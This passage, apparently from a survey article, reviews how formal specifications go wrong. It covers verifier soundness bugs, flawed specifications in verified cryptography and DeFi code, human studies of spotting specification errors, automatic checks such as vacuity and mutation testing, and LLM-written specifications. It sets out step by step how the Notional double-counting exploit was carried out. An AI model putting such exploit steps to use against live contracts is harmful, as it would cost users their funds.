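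The core of a verifier can have bugs too, although the three tool bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were all outside it. In July 2026, somebody published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem in mathematics. Lean's kernel, the core program that checks every proof, accepted it, and so did a separately written checker. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) used the same flaw to prove that 0 = 1. Lean's developers had a fix ready four days after the false disproof appeared.

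Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploits a different Lean bug, this time outside the kernel. For one unusual input, a text function returned an empty result under its logical definition but the whole text when compiled. These results contradict each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. Lean's list of the proof's assumptions did show that the proof relied on the compiler, so a careful reader could have seen the risk.

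### The Notional check

In January 2022 a security researcher found a bug in Notional, a lending service on Ethereum. Borrowers have to deposit collateral worth more than their loans. An account could hold one currency in a special format, and the program kept a separate list of its other currencies. Immunefi's *Notional Double Counting Free Collateral Bugfix Review* describes the attack:

1. The attacker chooses some other currency, such as ETH, for the special format.
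2. The attacker deposits DAI, which the program adds to the ordinary list.
3. The attacker switches the special format to DAI. The program should now remove DAI from the ordinary list, but it doesn't.
4. The program counts the DAI twice, so the attacker can borrow against collateral that doesn't exist.

The researcher showed on a copy of the blockchain that an attacker could use the bug to drain all 26.2 million DAI from one market. Notional fixed it before anyone lost money and paid a $1 million reward.

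Three audits and formal verification had all missed the bug. According to Notional's *Critical Bug Payout Report*, the verification included a check designed to detect this vulnerability, but the check was constructed incorrectly.

Notional's report doesn't explain the mistake. Such a check can fail by being vacuous, and Certora, whose verification tool Notional used, gives an example in *Rule Sanity Checks* that shows how hard this can be to see. The example rule says that if someone deposits money and then transfers it, the recipient ends up with a positive balance. The rule uses the same details for both calls, including the attached payment. But a deposit fails without a payment, and a transfer fails with one. No run of the program reaches the final condition, so the rule passes whatever the contract does with the money. Each line looks reasonable, and only someone who knows how both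 functions treat payments would see the contradiction.

### Errors in verified cryptography

Correct specifications should be easier to write for cryptography, because public standards define exactly what each algorithm must compute. The firm Cryspen publishes libcrux, a partly verified library that includes ML-KEM, a US standard for exchanging keys. ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3,328 to d bits and later expands them. Both steps round the result of a division. To round a division by N, a program adds N/2 before dividing and drops the remainder. Compression divides by 3,329, so it adds 1,664. Expansion divides by 2^d, so it should add 2^(d−1).

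Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports that the specification added 1,664 in both places. With d = 1, it expanded 0 to (0 + 1,664) / 2 = 832 instead of 0. The program used the correct formula. Symbolic Software is in an open dispute with Cryspen, but anyone can check this arithmetic.

The error survived for 18 months because the build system accepted the proof linking the program to the specification without running it. Because the program and the specification disagreed, the proof could not have been completed, and trying to complete it would probably have exposed the mistake. The project's documentation nevertheless listed the module as verified.

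Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, counts 13 vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software, so his count isn't independent confirmation. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, replies for Cryspen that the firm documents which parts it has proved and that verified libraries still need testing. He also describes HACL*, an older library he worked on, which has 245,000 lines of verified code. In nine years of use, its developers found specification errors twice. Users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code.

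The AI agents in Philipp's project made a different kind of mistake. They wrote a large collection of security software in Ada/SPARK, a language designed for verification, and the prover accepted all 49,280 statements it had to check. One program implemented FrodoKEM, another key-exchange method, which comes in several sizes. FrodoKEM packs a message into a list of numbers, and the larger sizes need more bits in each number than the smallest. The agent used two bits for every size, which is correct only for the smallest. That size passed its tests as well as its proofs, and only a comparison with published correct outputs for the larger sizes revealed the error.

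Philipp describes this as a correct proof of a wrong specification. The specification may be closer to missing than wrong, because the FrodoKEM proofs covered only run-time errors, such as numbers growing too large or reads outside an array, and included no definition of what the program should compute.

The same is true of the project's SSH program, which sets up encrypted connections. It derives keys by combining four pieces of data in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. All the proofs succeeded, and the connection started normally because that step doesn't use those keys. The first encrypted message then failed when the program was run against OpenSSH, an independent SSH program. If the agent's code had been running at both ends, both would have derived the same wrong keys and the messages would have decrypted correctly.

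### Failed proofs

A failed proof can mean that the program is wrong, that the specification is wrong, or that the tool needs more help. MakerDAO, which issues DAI, had a rule that the total debt in its system equals the total amount of DAI. The system had been in use for four years when a prover found a sequence of calls that broke the rule, and the fault was in the code. Trail of Bits later found the same bug in less than a minute with random testing. The firm sells this kind of testing, but its comparison suggests that writing down the rule mattered more than the choice of tool.

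In *KVERUS*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write proofs for the memory manager of Asterinas, an operating system kernel. Developers had specified part of the design as 15 permitted transitions between states, with invariants that every transition must preserve. Their system, KVerus, proved the invariants for ten of the transitions. When the researchers examined the other five, they found problems in the specification rather than missing steps in the proofs.

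One transition let a processor that was locking a branch of a tree of memory pages skip an empty part of the branch. The specification omitted two conditions: that the processor was still inside its branch, and that the skipped part was not the whole branch. Without the first condition, the processor could move past the end of the branch, which broke an invariant, so no proof could succeed. A human expert identified and added both conditions.

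KVerus can't determine whether a specification is right. The error was discovered because the developers had described the system twice, as transitions and as invariants, and the two descriptions conflicted. IronFleet's specification had no statement about repeated requests, so no such conflict could arise.

### Weighing the evidence

Verification seems to have removed the errors it targeted. Fonseca and colleagues specifically looked for protocol bugs in the three verified systems and found none after months of searching. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems, and 12 of the 555 bugs were in protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users.

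Another argument for verification is that a specification is often much shorter than the program, so people can review it more carefully. *Not All Specifications Are Created Equal (2024)* distinguishes specifications that record what people want from those that only help the prover. Only the first kind can misstate their intent, so the second kind needs less careful review. The remaining review matters more with AI, because proofs now take much less human work. Philipp estimates that the FrodoKEM work took six hours of human supervision, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer.

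A short specification is not always possible, though. The Asterinas tasks averaged 193 lines of specification, about as many lines as their proofs. An error in a short specification can also go unnoticed for a long time, as the single wrong constant in ML-KEM did.

The known errors are concentrated in the specification and in the places where verified code interacts with something else. We should partly expect this, because a proof can't rule out errors there. It may also reflect where people looked. Fonseca and colleagues focused on source code and specifications and excluded bugs in the operating system and hardware, so they could have missed errors elsewhere in the trusted computing base.

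These findings do not give a general rate of specification errors. Fonseca and colleagues found two errors in three research prototypes, Bhargavan reports two in nine years of a mature library, and Goldweber and colleagues found ten with tools built to look for them. The projects differ in size, age and how thoroughly people searched them for errors. A specification error can also go unnoticed while the program happens to be correct, so these counts are minimums.

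## How well people spot errors in a specification

Proof tools and test runners do not check whether the specification itself is correct, so people have to read it and find the errors. Researchers have measured how well people do this by giving them documents, formulas or assertions with known errors and counting how many they find.

### Many teams, one document

In an *inspection*, reviewers read a document separately and then meet to pool the faults they have found. Large meetings are inefficient because most people in them stay quiet. In *N-Fold Inspection* (1990), Martin and Tsai proposed giving the same document to several small teams instead. To test this, they planted 99 faults in a 22-page requirements document for a railway traffic control system and gave teams of three final-year students six hours to find them.

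Schneider, Tsai and Martin repeated the experiment with nine teams in *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents* (1992). The average team found 35.1% of the faults, and the nine teams together found 77.8%, according to *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method* by Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi. Kantorowitz and his colleagues ran similar experiments at the Technion in Israel. Students inspected a two-page document that described a system for a costume shop and contained 18 planted faults. Over three runs, one team found 38.9% of the faults on average, and seven teams together found 83.3%. Giving the students 40 minutes instead of 20 made almost no difference. First-year students did worse, with 22.9% for one team and 62.1% for eight.

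The teams found surprisingly few of the same faults, which is why extra teams helped. In the first costume shop run, most faults were found by fewer than half of the seven teams, and no fault was found by all seven.

But the teams also tended to miss the same faults. If each of the nine teams in the railway experiment had had an independent 35.1% chance of finding each fault, together they would have found about 98% of the faults, but they found only 78%. Some faults are harder to see, and a new team mostly finds the easier ones again. Kantorowitz and colleagues fitted a model in which final-year students never find much more than 80%, however many teams take part. This limit is probably too low, because the model treats any fault that no team found as impossible to find. If each team had a 10% chance of finding a fault, seven teams would all miss it almost half the time.

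All these percentages depend on which faults the researchers chose to plant. For example, one fault in the costume shop document was that it left out online help, which a reader could reasonably think the shop didn't need.

### Independent authors with the same blind spots

A project can also ask several people to write the same thing independently and then compare the results. This works well if they make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two American universities the same requirements document, and each student independently wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor.

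Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million test inputs. Six programs never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem, such as special cases in the geometry.

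These errors were in the programs, not the requirements, and joint failures were still rare. Comparing several programs would have caught many of the individual mistakes, but it could not have caught a mistake in the requirements document, because all 27 programmers worked from it.

People who write or review specifications probably also overlook some of the same things when they share training and background documents. A second reviewer is still worth having, but someone who knows different facts, such as the engineer responsible for Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors, may catch more errors than several extra programmers would.

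### Misreadings of temporal logic

A formal notation removes ambiguity from a specification, but people can still misread it. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) describes how a system's state may change over time, and engineers use it to verify software and plan robots' movements. Its main operators are "always", "eventually", "until" and "after", which here means "in the next state".

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) first had 90 students write and answer questions about linear temporal logic (LTL) to find out which questions were difficult. They then gave some of these questions to three other groups. The researchers in these groups worked mostly in formal methods or artificial intelligence, and all had used or studied LTL before.

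| Group | Errors in turning a formula into English | Errors in turning English into a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

One question asked for a formula meaning that a red light is on in exactly one state, which need not be the first. Two formal methods researchers and 15 students made the same kind of mistake, as in this answer:

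```
eventually (Red and after (always (not Red)))
```

The formula requires some state in which the light is on and after which it is never on again. Suppose the light goes on, off, on, and then stays off. The third state satisfies the condition, so the formula accepts this sequence even though the light was on twice. The people who wrote it seem to have assumed that "eventually" picks out the *first* time the light comes on. A correct version also rules out anything earlier:

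```
(not Red) until (Red and after (always (not Red)))
```

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out an "always". For example, `always (Red => eventually Blue)` means that whenever the red light is on, the blue light must be on then or later. Without the "always", the rule applies only to the first state. Both this mistake and the one about the red light make the specification too weak.

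Some misreadings come from everyday English. In LTL, "x until y" requires y to happen at some point, but half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 missed this at least once when translating formulas. The formula also lets x stay true after y happens. *Eventually, Understanding*, a set of slides on teaching LTL by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), contrasts this with the mistaken reading that x must stop. A reviewer who reads the formula aloud as "x until y" will sound right whichever meaning they have in mind, so a misreading can go unnoticed.

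The participants had no tool for checking what their formulas meant, and such a tool might have caught some of the errors. Experience helps but doesn't prevent all mistakes. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues' follow-up study of further groups, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, again found mistakes among experts.

### Judging assertions written by a language model

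Programmers increasingly have to review code and tests written by language models. One proposal is to have them review short assertions instead of whole programs. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether people can do this reliably.

The participants were 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, recruited through three American universities and contacts at software companies. The study used 26 short functions from HumanEval, a set of programming problems published by OpenAI. Each function had one correct and one incorrect postcondition, both written by a language model. Each participant saw ten functions, each with a description, a postcondition and sometimes a comment explaining the postcondition. Participants had to assume that the function was right and judge whether the postcondition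 described it correctly. They also rated how completely the postcondition described the function and how confident they were.

Participants recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from random guessing. Their average confidence was around 4 out of 5 regardless of whether the postcondition was correct or they had judged it correctly. If half of a tool's assertions are incorrect and its users perform like these participants, about 41% of the assertions they accept will be incorrect.

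The largest gap was for a function called `common`, which takes two lists and returns the distinct elements that appear in both, in order. The incorrect postcondition keeps every value in the first list that is also in the second, without removing repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1], but the postcondition requires [1, 1]. Only 10% of the participants who saw this postcondition noticed that it was wrong, whereas 92% recognised the correct version.

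Kaufman and Murali suggest that people may be inclined to accept what an AI has written, or that finding a flaw may be harder than confirming that there isn't one. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it included no assertions written by people. But a habit of saying yes can't fully explain the results, because for one function, `match_parens`, 82% caught the incorrect postcondition and only 18% recognised the correct one.

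Participants who caught an incorrect postcondition took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted it took 97 seconds. Neither programming experience nor experience writing assertions predicted accuracy. The incorrect postconditions were slightly more complex, but this didn't explain the difference either.

The explanatory comments gave no overall benefit, which surprised the researchers, who had registered a prediction that they would help. Even comments that matched the postcondition exactly didn't significantly improve accuracy compared with no comment. When comments left out part of the postcondition, participants were less accurate than with exact comments, and more confident than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99). The evidence for the loss of accuracy is fairly weak, because the p-value was 0.037 and the study made many comparisons. The lack of any clear benefit matters more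 than this loss for people who hope that a model's explanation will make its assertions easy to check.

In this experiment, a postcondition counted as incorrect only if it rejected some right answer, which makes it too strong in the terms used earlier. One that was merely too weak counted as correct. Running the function would expose many of the errors that participants missed, but it would not expose a weak assertion.

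Among the correct postconditions, those that could detect more deliberately introduced bugs tended to get higher completeness ratings from participants, with a correlation of only 0.18. Kaufman and Murali take the correlation as a sign that developers have an intuitive sense of completeness. It is so weak, however, that a reviewer's rating would be a poor guide to whether a particular postcondition leaves something out.

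The functions were also small, and the language models that wrote the assertions are now old. Newer models presumably make fewer mistakes, but the ones they still make may be harder to spot.

### Why omissions are hard to see

A reviewer can find a contradiction by comparing two statements. The costume shop document required a list of customers active over the last three years, but elsewhere had the system delete customer records after two. Six of the seven teams in the first run noticed this. When a document omits something, every sentence in it can still make sense, so the reviewer has to think of what is missing.

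Going by the paper's numbering, the three faults that no team found in that run were all omissions: the missing online help, the undefined contents of an invoice, and stock records that didn't separate seasonal items from others. This is only weak evidence that omissions are harder to spot. Eleven of the 18 faults were omissions, so three faults picked at random would all be omissions about one time in five.

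Results that Kantorowitz and colleagues discarded support the same explanation. In one class, the instructor forgot to tell the students to look for missing information and missing functions, and they found only a few faults of these kinds. This was not a planned comparison, but it suggests that reviewers tend to check only what is written unless someone asks them to look for what is missing.

The `common` postcondition fits too. It was too strong, but the cause was a missing step, the removal of repeats, and everything it did contain looked reasonable. Kaufman and Murali give another example, an assertion for a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. If the function's answer is "true", the assertion looks for a close pair. If the answer is "false", it checks nothing, so a function that always returns "false" would pass. (The assertion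 has a second error. It skips pairs with equal values when it should only avoid comparing a number with itself, so it wrongly rejects "true" for a list containing the same number twice.)

Omissions are much easier to see when another text mentions the missing item. Kaufman and Murali asked ten more programmers to judge five postconditions each while thinking aloud. One function should accept only whole numbers, and several participants noticed at once that its postcondition didn't check for this. They had compared the postcondition point by point with the function, where the requirement was written down. The researchers who overlooked IronFleet's missing rule about repeated requests had no such text to compare the specification with.

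### Reading with a specific task

If reviewers look mainly at what is in front of them, giving each one something particular to look for should help. Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili tested this with 48 graduate students. Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies and reported the results in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*. The reviewers worked in teams of three on two specifications, one for a car's cruise control, with 26 known faults, and one for a system that monitors water levels, with 42. None of the faults were planted.

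Some teams received only a description of the possible kinds of fault. Others also had a checklist of questions, similar to those used in industry. In the remaining teams, each member followed a different *scenario*, a step-by-step procedure for finding one kind of fault. The three scenarios covered inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, and missing or ambiguous functions.

Student teams using scenarios found 51% of the faults and professional teams using them found 38%, compared with 35% and 21% for the other two methods combined. The checklist was no better than the plain description, and the professionals did worse with it. The researchers estimated that the scenarios covered only about half of the faults that the checklist did, so reviewers seem to find more faults by doing a narrow task thoroughly than by doing a broad one.

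The professionals found fewer faults than the students with every method. This may be because the specifications used a formal tabular notation and the students were taking a course in formal methods.

The evidence for scenarios is encouraging but limited. The people who designed the scenarios also ran the experiments, and the professionals used scenarios in only four inspections, finding between 27% and 55% of the faults. Even with the best method, the average professional team missed most of the faults.

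The team meetings achieved little. In the average meeting of professionals, reviewers found 5% of the faults for the first time but failed to report another 6.7% that one of them had already noticed alone. Collecting each reviewer's written notes might work as well and would take less time.

Concrete examples may also help, though there is less evidence for them. Some of the LTL students thought one formula meant that a light blinks forever, but it only requires something to happen *if* the light comes on, so a light that never comes on satisfies it too. Greenman and colleagues suggest that people might have avoided this error if the question had also asked for one sequence that satisfies the formula and one that doesn't, but they didn't test this.

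In the think-aloud study, participants gave a wrong judgement in 11 of 50 cases, and relied on intuition in seven of those. Other methods included comparing clauses, tracing the logic, and working through inputs that should pass or fail. In 18 of the 29 cases where participants decided that a postcondition was wrong, they worked through an input that would make it fail, usually to confirm a suspicion they already had. Requiring reviewers to look for such an input every time, even when the specification seems fine, might catch more errors but would take longer.

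## Automatic checks for errors in a specification

Automatic tools can do some of the searching that human reviewers tend to skip. They check for signs of errors in a specification, such as a condition that never applies or a useless program that satisfies the specification. The table lists the main methods.

| Method | What it needs | Sign of a possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuity check | The specification, usually with a program or proof | The proof succeeds even when its goal is "false" |
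| Small proof | The specification and a concrete case | The specification accepts a bad result or rejects a good one |
| Mutating the specification | The specification and a verified program | The program also meets a stricter specification |
| Mutating the program | The specification and a verified program | A program that behaves differently also passes |
| Disproof | One or more specifications | No program can meet them |

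### Conditions that never apply

*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) uses a common example of a vacuous specification, "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment". A system that never makes a request satisfies this specification, regardless of how it handles acknowledgments.

Certora's *Common Pitfalls* describes a test for vacuous rules. The prover runs each rule a second time, with all its assertions removed and a single "assert false" at the end. Normally the second run fails, because some execution reaches the false assertion. If it passes, no execution gets that far, so the rule's original success is no evidence that the code is correct. This test would catch the deposit-and-transfer rule described earlier, whose two calls needed contradictory payments. Goldweber and colleagues say that part of Notional's specification was vacuous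 too, which would explain why verification missed the double counting.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) applies the same idea to mathematical theorems written in Lean. Its tool replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and checks whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the theorem's assumptions probably contradict each other. Mei and Douglas added this check because of a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals. Language models had reviewed the theorem and judged it faithful to its source, but its assumptions about the completeness and the order of the zeros were incompatible.

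The full tool also includes a language-model review and a numerical test. On a set of 471 statements, 4.8% of those the tool accepted were wrong, compared with 15.7% for GPT-5.5 reviewing alone. But the tool flagged 45% of the correct statements, compared with 18% for GPT-5.5. These figures don't measure how much the vacuity check contributed.

A vacuity check of this kind detects only extreme cases, because one execution that reaches the end is enough to pass. A sorting specification that requires its input to be sorted already would pass, since sorted lists exist. A postcondition that is always true would also pass, because the check replaces the postcondition with "assert false". Some warnings are also unimportant. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers don't consider every vacuity a problem. For example, a rule about handling a fault may never apply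 because the component can't have that fault.

According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), vacuity checks are standard in commercial model checkers, which explore a system's possible states, but there is no equivalent for the tests and commands that check AI agents' work.

### IronSpec's sanity checker and small proofs

Goldweber and colleagues built IronSpec to test specifications written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Its simplest part, the sanity checker, checks which inputs and outputs the postconditions mention. It gives a serious warning if the postconditions don't depend on the input at all or don't constrain the output at all, and a milder one if they constrain only part of the output. The ascending-order specification gets a serious warning because it never mentions the input list.

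The sanity checker is fast because it doesn't try to prove anything, though this means it can't determine whether a condition is correct. Requiring the output to be as long as the input would remove the serious warning about the sorting specification, but the specification would still accept [1, 42, 100, 200] as the result of sorting [1, 6, 7, 2].

IronSpec's second technique is a small proof about a concrete case, much like a unit test. Suppose a tester wants to know whether the ascending-order specification rejects the output [42, 500] for the input [42, 1, 500]. The verifier fails to prove that it does. This failure is inconclusive, because the verifier may need more help with the proof, so the tester has it try to prove that the specification accepts the output. That proof succeeds, so the specification accepts an output that is missing a number.

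The researchers wrote 70 of these proofs for five simple specifications, and only 21 needed extra lines to help the verifier. Like unit tests, the proofs depend on well-chosen cases. When the researchers tried 21 proofs on ten faulty sorting specifications, two caught no faults because their cases were too easy.

The third technique is mutating the specification, described below. The researchers tested 14 specifications, eight with artificial errors and six from real verified systems. They found ten errors in the six real specifications, at least one in each, and the systems' developers confirmed them. The first hint came from the sanity checker for five of these errors, from small proofs for three, and from mutation for two.

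Two of the errors were in an encryption library from Amazon Web Services. The postconditions for encrypting and decrypting covered only part of the output, so an encryption function that returned a single zero byte for every message would have passed verification. The library's code appeared to be correct, as did the code affected by the other three errors that the sanity checker found. As with IronFleet, the danger was that verification could miss bugs introduced by later changes to the code.

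### Three errors in a blockchain protocol

The three errors found with small proofs were all in the specification of QBFT, a protocol that lets a group of servers agree on the next block of a blockchain even if some are malicious. A server accepts a block by signing it with a "commit seal", and a block with enough seals is final. QBFT's developers had proved that honest servers always end up with consistent blockchains. The proof relied on a model of what a malicious server can do, which is a domain assumption in Jackson and Zave's terms.

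Goldweber and colleagues tested whether this model allowed something any attacker could do. A malicious server receives a proposal that already carries enough seals, copies the block and the seals into another type of message, and sends it. The verifier proved that the model forbade this. The model let malicious servers copy seals only from certain types of message, which made them weaker than real ones.

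When the researchers corrected this, the main safety proof failed, and they found a sequence of events that violated safety. This happened because the model also let malicious servers attach honest servers' seals to a proposal without having received them, which amounts to forging signatures and should be impossible. The third error was an overly loose specification of the function that creates new blocks. It allowed even an honest server to propose a block that already had enough seals.

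The original proof had succeeded because the unrealistic limit on copying seals hid the effects of the other two errors. The breakdown depended on forged seals, so it doesn't show that QBFT itself is unsafe. The researchers were not experts in QBFT, but they had to know what an attacker should and shouldn't be able to do before they could choose the right cases.

### Changing the specification or the program

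IronSpec mutates the specification of a program that has already passed verification. It changes one operator or variable at a time, for example replacing "less than or equal to" with "less than". It discards changes that make the specification vacuous and changes that only loosen it, since the program would meet a looser specification automatically. Then it runs the full proof again. If the program also meets the stricter version, the original specification allows something the program never does, and a person has to decide whether the specification should allow it.

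In daisy-nfsd, a verified file server, mutation led the researchers to a specification that would have accepted a server that always returned an error for certain operations, a weakness the developers already knew about. Across all the experiments, 61 changes survived, and the researchers considered 13 of them false alarms. Eleven of those 13 concerned QBFT's model of malicious servers and led the researchers to suspect that the model was too restrictive, so mutation also deserves some credit for finding the QBFT errors.

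*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) changes the program instead of the specification. If the changed program still passes verification, the specification may be too weak. In one example, a program returns the elements that two arrays have in common. Its specification required every returned element to be in both arrays, but didn't require the program to return every shared element. Deleting the step that adds elements to the result makes the program always return an empty list, but it still passes verification.

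Changing the program can expose errors that changing the specification misses. The ladder specification from earlier, which requires only that the number of added rungs not be negative, is an example. Small edits could make it require a positive number, or exactly zero, but the correct program breaks both of these rules for some ladders. Neither edit survives, so IronSpec's mutation step would give no warning. Replacing the program with "return 0" exposes the weakness immediately. (IronSpec's sanity checker would also notice it, because the condition never mentions the ladder.)

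The main drawback is that many changes to a program make no difference to its results. If a loop counts up to 10 in steps of one, it stops at the same point whether the condition is "less than 10" or "not equal to 10". Such changes always survive, so someone has to check the survivors. Amaral and colleagues generated 118,458 changed programs from 794 originals, examined 284 survivors by hand and found five weak specifications. These counts don't give a rate of false alarms, because several survivors can result from the same weakness.

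In *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems*, Ji (2023) uses a program's existing tests to judge which gaps in its specification are intentional. If a changed program passes verification but fails a test, the gap is evidently unintentional, because someone cared enough about that behaviour to test it. Ji used this method to confirm 13 gaps in the specification of the Diem payment network and 21 in that of Amazon's code for TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. The method works only for behaviour that the tests cover.

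### Proving that an output is unique

DafnyCert, the tool by Silva and colleagues, removes much of this guesswork. It first tries to prove that a specification allows only one output for each input. If that fails, it looks for evidence that the specification allows two outputs for some input.

For a function f with precondition P and postcondition Q, the proof uses two copies of the same call:

```
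method check(x1, x2)
    requires x1 = x2, and both satisfy P
    ensures y1 = y2
{
    y1 := f(x1)
    y2 := f(x2)
}
```

This may look trivial, since an ordinary function gives the same answer twice. But when Dafny's verifier reaches a call, it ignores the code of f and uses only its contract. It knows that Q(x, y1) and Q(x, y2) are true, and nothing else about the results. The proof can therefore succeed only if, for every permitted x,

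Q(x, y1) and Q(x, y2) together imply y1 = y2

In other words, A(x) has at most one member. The original program has passed verification, so A(x) also has at least one.

For the ladder, the verifier can establish only that neither result is negative, so it can't prove that they are equal. DafnyCert then changes the program, and one of the changed versions is "return 0", which passes verification. DafnyCert generates valid ladders, runs the original and this version on them, and records a ladder for which the results differ, so that anyone can rerun the comparison.

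Running both programs rules out changes that make no difference, which are very common. For 72 methods (Dafny's term for procedures), the output was unique but DafnyCert couldn't prove it unaided. In 61 of these, at least one changed program had passed verification.

The researchers applied DafnyCert to 3,910 methods from two benchmarks. The specifications of 587 methods fixed the output, while those of the other 3,323 allowed more than one. The tool settled 91.3% of the cases without help. For the rest, a language model or one of the researchers constructed the evidence, which had to pass the same automatic checks.

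Both benchmarks had labelled some specifications "strong", meaning that they fully captured the task. In VeriEquivBench, where a language model had written the specifications, 252 of the 359 "strong" specifications in single-method files (70.2%) allowed more than one output. In Dafny-Synthesis, where people had assigned the labels, 19 out of 185 did.

The 70% figure is weak evidence of how well language models judge specifications. VeriEquivBench labelled each specification only by which step of an automatic process had produced it, and nobody had assessed the specification itself. When the researchers read ten specifications that were labelled weak but allowed only one output for each input, all ten matched their task descriptions.

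The 3,323 underdetermined specifications can't all be counted as mistakes either. DafnyCert would classify a specification as weak even if it left open only the order of two customers called Smith, which may not matter.

One specification in Dafny-Synthesis allowed exactly one output for every input, but not the one the task description asked for. The researchers found this by reading the description.

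### Specifications that fail or conflict

Mutation and uniqueness proofs mostly find specifications that are too weak. To find ones that are too strong, a tool or an AI agent can try to prove that no program meets them. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, used this method while building a benchmark for AI agents that write and verify software. They translated parts of 43 real projects into Lean, with 2,705 specifications. An impossible specification would make the agents look less capable than they are, so the agents could submit a proof that:

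- the benchmark's own reference program breaks a specification
- no program can meet a specification
- several specifications are possible separately but not together

The researchers compared each submission with the original software and confirmed 38 defective specifications, about 1.4% of the total, in nine of the 43 projects. They repaired all 38 before release. There were fewer separate mistakes than defective specifications. Mistranslated definitions caused 18 of the defects, 16 of them in one project. Missing conditions caused another 17. For example, one rule for combining two lists of bits was true only if the lists had the same length, but it did not include that condition.

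One conflict concerned Base64, a way of writing binary data as text. One specification required the program to recognise "=" as padding, while another required it to reject every character between "9" and "A" in the standard character order, a range that includes "=". Each specification is reasonable on its own, and both had passed manual review. Excluding "=" from the second specification resolved the conflict.

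Some of the defects would hardly matter in practice. Four specifications about counting bits failed only if the count was too large for a 64-bit number, which would take more than two million terabytes of data. They were still false as written, so no agent could have proved them. The researchers' first repair was also wrong, and one of the two auditing agents rejected it.

Of the 38 defects, Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 and OpenAI's Codex found 30, with 25 in common. If the two agents missed defects independently of each other, this overlap would imply about 40 defects in total, so few would remain undetected. But human reviewers on the same team tend to miss the same faults, and AI agents may do so too.

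Even a perfect audit of this kind would miss specifications that are too weak. For example, a postcondition that every output meets conflicts with nothing. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their audit can't show that a specification is correct or complete, and they relied on manual review for that.

### Errors that these checks can't find

All these methods compare a specification with itself, with a program or with examples. They can find a missing condition if it is reflected elsewhere in the specification, in the program or in the examples. IronFleet's specification omitted the rule about repeated requests, but its program followed the rule, so removing the rule from the program could reveal the gap. If the programmers had forgotten the rule too, the program would have matched the specification, and mutation could not have revealed the gap because there would have been no rule to remove.

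Mars Polar Lander's touchdown rule would have been even harder to catch. Suppose its engineers had written formally that the software must report a landing exactly when a working sensor gives two touchdown readings in a row. This rule is neither vacuous nor contradictory, and it fixes the output for every sequence of readings, so a uniqueness proof would succeed. If someone changed the program to wait for three readings, verification would fail, and that failure would make the specification look strong. A small proof about a false signal at 1,500 metres could have exposed the error, but only if the person choosing the cases had known about the signal or thought to ask what the sensors do when the legs unfold.

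## Specifications, postconditions and tests written by language models

Programmers often leave out the conditions that determine what a function should return, but a language model can write such conditions in a minute or two from a description of the task. In 2026, several research groups measured how often these generated specifications match the descriptions. Most groups tested each specification on results already known to be right or wrong.

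### Correctness and completeness

Researchers usually score a postcondition on both correctness and completeness. It is *correct* if A(x), the set of outputs it admits, contains every right output, and too strong otherwise. It is *complete* if A(x) contains no wrong output, and too weak otherwise.

*Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) uses a function that returns the largest number in a list to show how the two scores can diverge.

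| Postcondition | Right result: -2 for the list -5, -2, -10 | Wrong result: 20 for the list 5, 2, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The result is in the list, and nothing in the list is larger | Accepts | Rejects |
| The same, and the result is not negative | Rejects | Rejects |
| Nothing in the list is larger than the result | Accepts | Accepts |

Only the first postcondition gets both cases right. The second is complete but incorrect, because its author assumed the list contains no negative numbers. The third is correct but incomplete, because it doesn't require the result to come from the list.

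Neither score is enough alone, because a postcondition can accept every correct result by always being true, or reject every wrong one by always being false. Most of the studies below therefore count a specification as successful only if it passes every test of both kinds. They score preconditions the same way, using valid and invalid inputs.

### From single functions to whole projects

*CODESPECBENCH* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on single functions and whole software projects. For the single functions, a model read one of 2,494 problems from the programming site LeetCode and wrote a precondition and a postcondition in Python. The researchers ran these on about 218 test cases per problem, which included both correct and incorrect outputs. The correct outputs came from LeetCode's judging system, and the incorrect ones came from faulty programs that language models had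 written.

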